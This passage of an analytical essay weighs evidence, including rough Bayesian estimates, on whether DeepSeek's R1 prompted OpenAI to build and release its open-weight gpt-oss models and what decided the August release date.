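There is little sign that DeepSeek's methods shaped gpt-oss, although Interconnected said there was a lot of R1 in it. One of the most distinctive features of DeepSeek's models is that they save memory by compressing what they store about earlier text. gpt-oss instead uses an older technique, grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the model share the same stored information. OpenAI traces the rest of the design to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both gpt-oss and R1 use a mixture of experts, but so did many other models by 2025.

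The visible reasoning is also weak evidence of R1's influence. OpenAI could hide o1's reasoning because o1 ran on OpenAI's servers. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can read everything it writes, so an open reasoning model shows its reasoning whether or not R1 influenced its developer. Interconnected itself gives another reason for the change: people want to see each step when they let a model carry out long tasks.

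### An old plan and a new decision

OpenAI probably committed to opening a model between 11 and 70 days after R1's release. On day 11, Altman described on Reddit a discussion in which colleagues disagreed. By day 28 he was writing about the company's "next open source project", and on day 70 OpenAI promised an open language model. Unless Altman was concealing a decision already made when he posted on Reddit, OpenAI decided after R1's release.

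OpenAI was considering an open model more than two years before R1, but it abandoned or postponed the idea at least once, even while Meta was publishing one Llama model after another. That delay weakens the argument, based on the 2022 email and the 2023 report, that OpenAI would have opened a model sooner or later regardless of R1.

In the March announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been thinking about an open model for a long time "but other priorities took precedence", and that now it felt important. That fits an idea OpenAI had set aside better than a plan it was steadily pursuing. He didn't say there why OpenAI returned to the idea, but something changed between 31 January, when openness was not a top priority, and 31 March, when OpenAI announced a model. Returning to an old idea counts as a response to a rival's release if the company would have left the idea alone without that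 release.

R1 could have changed OpenAI's mind by making an open release less costly. Gordon reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, told a conference in July 2025 that leading developers have a valuable asset they would rather sell, whereas followers publish models to show how advanced they are. After R1, anyone could download a model about as good as o1 for free, so OpenAI would lose fewer sales by giving away something similar, and it could still charge for anything better. gpt-oss fits this pattern, because OpenAI kept GPT-5 closed. But any strong open model would have had the same effect, so OpenAI might have faced the same choice a few months later because of Alibaba's Qwen models.

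### Customers, Meta and politics

OpenAI explained the release by saying that customers wanted an open model. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said conversations with start-ups and developers had made clear how many needed to fine-tune a model for a special task, run it on their own premises or keep full control of their data. Willison (2025) quoted the statement on 1 April, a day after the announcement.

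People outside the company found this believable. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, gave the example of a manufacturer that wants AI in factory equipment that has no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, said OpenAI couldn't offer a large customer a complete system if part of it had to run in the customer's own data centre. Google could, because it had the open Gemma models as well as the closed Gemini ones. At launch, OpenAI named AI Sweden, Orange and Snowflake as early partners helping it learn about such uses, including hosting the models on their own premises.

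Customer demand is the best alternative to R1 as an explanation for why OpenAI released an open model, but it explains the timing poorly. Companies had wanted to keep their data private for years, and by 2025 they no longer had to accept a much worse model to do so. Lambert (2025), in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, wrote that the gap had narrowed and that open models were crossing "meaningful boundaries in performance". R1 was one of those models, so it may have created part of the demand that OpenAI heard about in early 2025.

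Meta is the competitor Altman alluded to. On the day of the announcement, he wrote that OpenAI wouldn't do anything "silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users from its open model. Meta's Llama licence had that limit. This suggests that Meta influenced the terms of gpt-oss's licence more than DeepSeek did. Meta may also have influenced the date of the announcement, because people expected Llama 4 in April, and it came out five days after OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI also announced a $40 billion funding round that day, which explains the date at least as well.

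Rao doubted that the open model was a big reaction to DeepSeek, though he said DeepSeek had shown that Chinese start-ups were no longer behind. He thought OpenAI had to take on Meta if it wanted influence among developers. But Meta's pressure, even if it was necessary, had not been enough by itself, because Meta had been publishing strong open models since 2023 without getting OpenAI to follow.

OpenAI's political reasons for releasing open weights are harder to separate from DeepSeek. Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's global affairs, wrote on 31 March that American-led "democratic AI" would need a balance of open and closed models to prevail over AI led by the Chinese Communist Party. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told the White House in a submission that choosing between open and closed models was a "false choice" and that the country needed both. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* quotes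 the submission.

In January, however, OpenAI had argued that the government and leading companies should protect the most capable American models from rivals trying to take the technology. Goldman adds that OpenAI had previously cited the risk of Chinese companies using its work as a reason not to release open models at all. Rao accused the company of "talking out of both sides". The two positions are compatible if OpenAI opens only weaker models, but the change of emphasis suggests that OpenAI used the political argument to support a decision it wanted to make for other reasons. The wish to please Washington probably had some influence, since OpenAI was asking the government for help at the time. But OpenAI could make the political argument because Chinese companies had released open models, including R1.

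### Altman's explanation in August

Altman was much more direct in comments CNBC published thirteen days after gpt-oss came out. He said it had been clear that if OpenAI didn't release open models, the world would be "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He said this was a factor in the decision "for sure", and that it "loomed large", though it wasn't the only one.

NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances* and Windows Central's *I'm worried about China* both reproduce these words from CNBC, so they count as one source. The occasion is slightly unclear. Windows Central calls it an interview and NDTV a media briefing, while Buntz (2025), in *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China*, mentions an on-the-record dinner with reporters on 14 August and further remarks reported over the following days. It would help to know whether Altman was answering an open question,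 such as "Why did you release this?", or one that invites a yes, such as "Were Chinese models a factor?"

Altman's statement deserves some weight because he was in a position to know and the admission was mildly embarrassing. It also went further than OpenAI had at launch, when the company told reporters that the models were a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. Altman acknowledged that there were other reasons, which makes his statement more believable, because someone using China purely as an excuse would have had little reason to mention them.

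But Altman made it after the fact, while warning that the United States was underestimating China, so it suited him to present gpt-oss as part of a contest with China. He also spoke about Chinese open models in general. NDTV's introduction names DeepSeek and Kimi K2, but he mentions neither in the words it quotes. K2 can't have influenced the decision to open the weights, because it came out 102 days after OpenAI announced that decision.

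Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that gpt-oss was a response to "a lot of the open source models out there". His description is closer to what Altman said than the headlines about R1 are.

### Updating the odds on openness

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how strongly this evidence supports the claim that, without R1, OpenAI would not have published an open language model by the end of 2025. The claim needs an end date because, given OpenAI's old plans, someone could otherwise reply that it would have published one eventually.

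This estimate starts from a 30 per cent prior that gpt-oss was a response to R1. The prior should be below half because customers, Meta and politics all pushed OpenAI towards an open-weight release, and Alibaba would have kept publishing models even without R1. It shouldn't be tiny, because most of those pressures already existed in 2024 and OpenAI did not give in to them then. The prior and the probabilities in the table are illustrative guesses.

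| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI committed to an open model within 70 days of R1 | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Lightcap gave customer demand as the reason | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Altman said Chinese open models loomed large | 50% | 25% | 2 |

The 20 per cent in the first row comes from assuming that, without R1's influence, OpenAI could have committed at any time over about a year and still released a model in August, and seventy days is about a fifth of a year. The Reddit remark, the poll and the announcement all belong in this row because each made the next more likely. Lightcap's statement counts only slightly against the claim, since companies talk about their customers whatever their motives are.

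Multiplying the ratios gives 3 × 0.75 × 2 = 4.5. The prior odds are 30:70, or 0.43, so the posterior odds are 0.43 × 4.5 = 1.93, which is a probability of 66 per cent.

The next table shows how much that number depends on the prior and on the weight given to Altman's August statement. The other two ratios stay the same.

| Prior belief | Ignore Altman (ratio 1) | Believe him somewhat (ratio 2) | Believe him strongly (ratio 4) |
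|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28% | 44% | 61% |
| 30% | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| 50% | 69% | 82% | 90% |

Reasonable people could put the probability anywhere from about 30 to 90 per cent. The prior matters a little more than Altman's statement. Moving down the middle column changes the answer by 38 points, and moving along the middle row changes it by 30. Two people could therefore agree about how honest Altman was being but disagree about gpt-oss because they differ over whether OpenAI would have released an open model anyway.

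The timing is also open to challenge, since open models had perhaps improved so much by early 2025 that OpenAI was likely to commit around then with or without R1. If the 20 per cent in the first row should be 40, its ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 and the result from 66 to 49 per cent.

The broader claim, that OpenAI would not have opened a model in 2025 if no Chinese developer had published a strong one, is more likely to be true. Its prior must be at least as high as the prior for R1 alone, say 45 per cent. The timing is weaker evidence here, because good Qwen models were available before January, so its likelihood ratio might be 2. Altman's statement fits this claim exactly, so its ratio might be 4. Multiplying these by Lightcap's 0.75 gives a combined ratio of 6 and a probability of 83 per cent.

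### Why 5 August?

R1 is a poor explanation for the release date. TechCrunch reported in April that OpenAI was aiming for early summer, but OpenAI postponed the model twice, the second time only days before the planned launch. A company hurrying to answer DeepSeek is unlikely to have done that. The delays are not evidence against R1's influence on the decision to release an open model, since a company can make such a decision quickly and still be slow to carry it out.

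Altman attributed the first delay to something "unexpected and quite amazing" that the research team had done and that needed more time, in a post of 10 June reproduced in PhoneArena's *'Something unexpected'*. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* points out that he never explained what it was. DeepSeek had released R1-0528, an improved R1, on 28 May, 13 days before the post. OpenAI may have wanted to catch up with it, but the only evidence for this is the order of the dates.

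The second delay has attracted more suspicion because Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the same day. OpenAI probably had time to see K2 and react, since postponing a launch takes no longer than writing a post. BGR dates Altman's post both to Friday and to 12 July, which was a Saturday, so he most likely wrote it on Friday evening in America, when it was already Saturday further east. Beijing is 15 hours ahead of San Francisco in July, so K2 may have been out for most of a day by then.

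Altman said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it couldn't take the weights back once it released them. The Decoder quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research on the model, making the same point. OpenAI did do some testing during the delay, although safety is a convenient excuse for a company whose model has just been overtaken. The evidence is that its comparisons include Qwen3 Thinking, which came out on 25 July, two weeks after the delay began.

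A report in The Verge on 10 July gives the suspicion some support. It said the coming model would match o3-mini, but gpt-oss-120b turned out to be close to o4-mini, a stronger model. OpenAI had 25 days between the delay and the release, long enough for more reinforcement learning. But people had been comparing the planned model with o3-mini since February, and the smaller gpt-oss model performs at about that level, so The Verge's source may have been describing the smaller model.

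If OpenAI was trying to overtake the Chinese models, it didn't succeed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b as the most intelligent American open model but behind R1 and Qwen3 235B, according to Interconnected. OpenAI had declined to publish comparisons with Chinese models at launch, which makes sense if it expected them to be unflattering. It released the model anyway, so beating those models was evidently not a condition for release. The chance that K2 caused the second delay is perhaps 15 per cent. K2 may also have helped to end that delay by making OpenAI's risk comparison more favourable.

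The policy dates explain even less. OpenAI had planned to launch in the week of 14 July, before the Action Plan came out, and had been using similar language since March. It wrote of building AI "on American rails" in its submission to the White House, and of "democratic AI rails" in the launch announcement. It released gpt-oss three days after the EU's cut-off for delayed compliance, so it evidently didn't think the extra time to comply was worth hurrying for.

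GPT-5 is a better explanation for the timing of gpt-oss. OpenAI controlled both release dates and had good reasons to put the open model first. If gpt-oss had come out a week after GPT-5, it would have looked like an afterthought. Instead, it got two days of attention before GPT-5 came out, and customers who liked it could soon pay for a better model.

After the July delay, OpenAI could have released gpt-oss on any of the 30 weekdays from 21 July to 29 August. Three of those days were in the week of GPT-5's release but before it, so a randomly chosen date would have a 10 per cent chance of being one of them. If OpenAI was coordinating the launches, the chance might be 50 per cent, since it could also have kept them well apart. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5, which would raise a 25 per cent probability of coordination to about 60 per cent. This calculation treats GPT-5's date as fixed,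 but OpenAI may have been adjusting both dates.

### A verdict for each decision

**Build.** R1 probably led OpenAI to build gpt-oss, with about 55 per cent confidence. This estimate follows from the verdict on openness. If there is a 66 per cent chance that R1 was decisive in OpenAI's decision to release the weights, and an 85 per cent chance that OpenAI built the model in order to open it, there is a 56 per cent chance that R1 was behind both decisions. The most useful document would be the pretraining log. A start date before 20 January would rule out R1 as the reason for building the model. If the design at that point already included versions small enough to run on other people's computers, the case that R1 led OpenAI to release the weights would also be weaker.

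OpenAI's decision to publish the weights was probably a response to R1 (about 65 per cent), and more likely a response to Chinese open models as a group (about 80 per cent). An internal proposal for the model, with a date, a budget and a list of staff, could change the first estimate most. One approved shortly before R1's release would lower it to about 16 per cent, assuming such a document was ten times as likely to exist if R1 was not decisive as if it was. A proposal from February that gave R1 as the reason would establish that the decision was a response to R1.

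R1 almost certainly did not determine gpt-oss's August release date (about 95 per cent confidence). Safety testing explains why gpt-oss missed July, and the GPT-5 launch probably explains why it came out the week it did. OpenAI's July and August launch calendar and its internal messages from 11 July would show whether the company was waiting for its own next model or worrying about Moonshot's.
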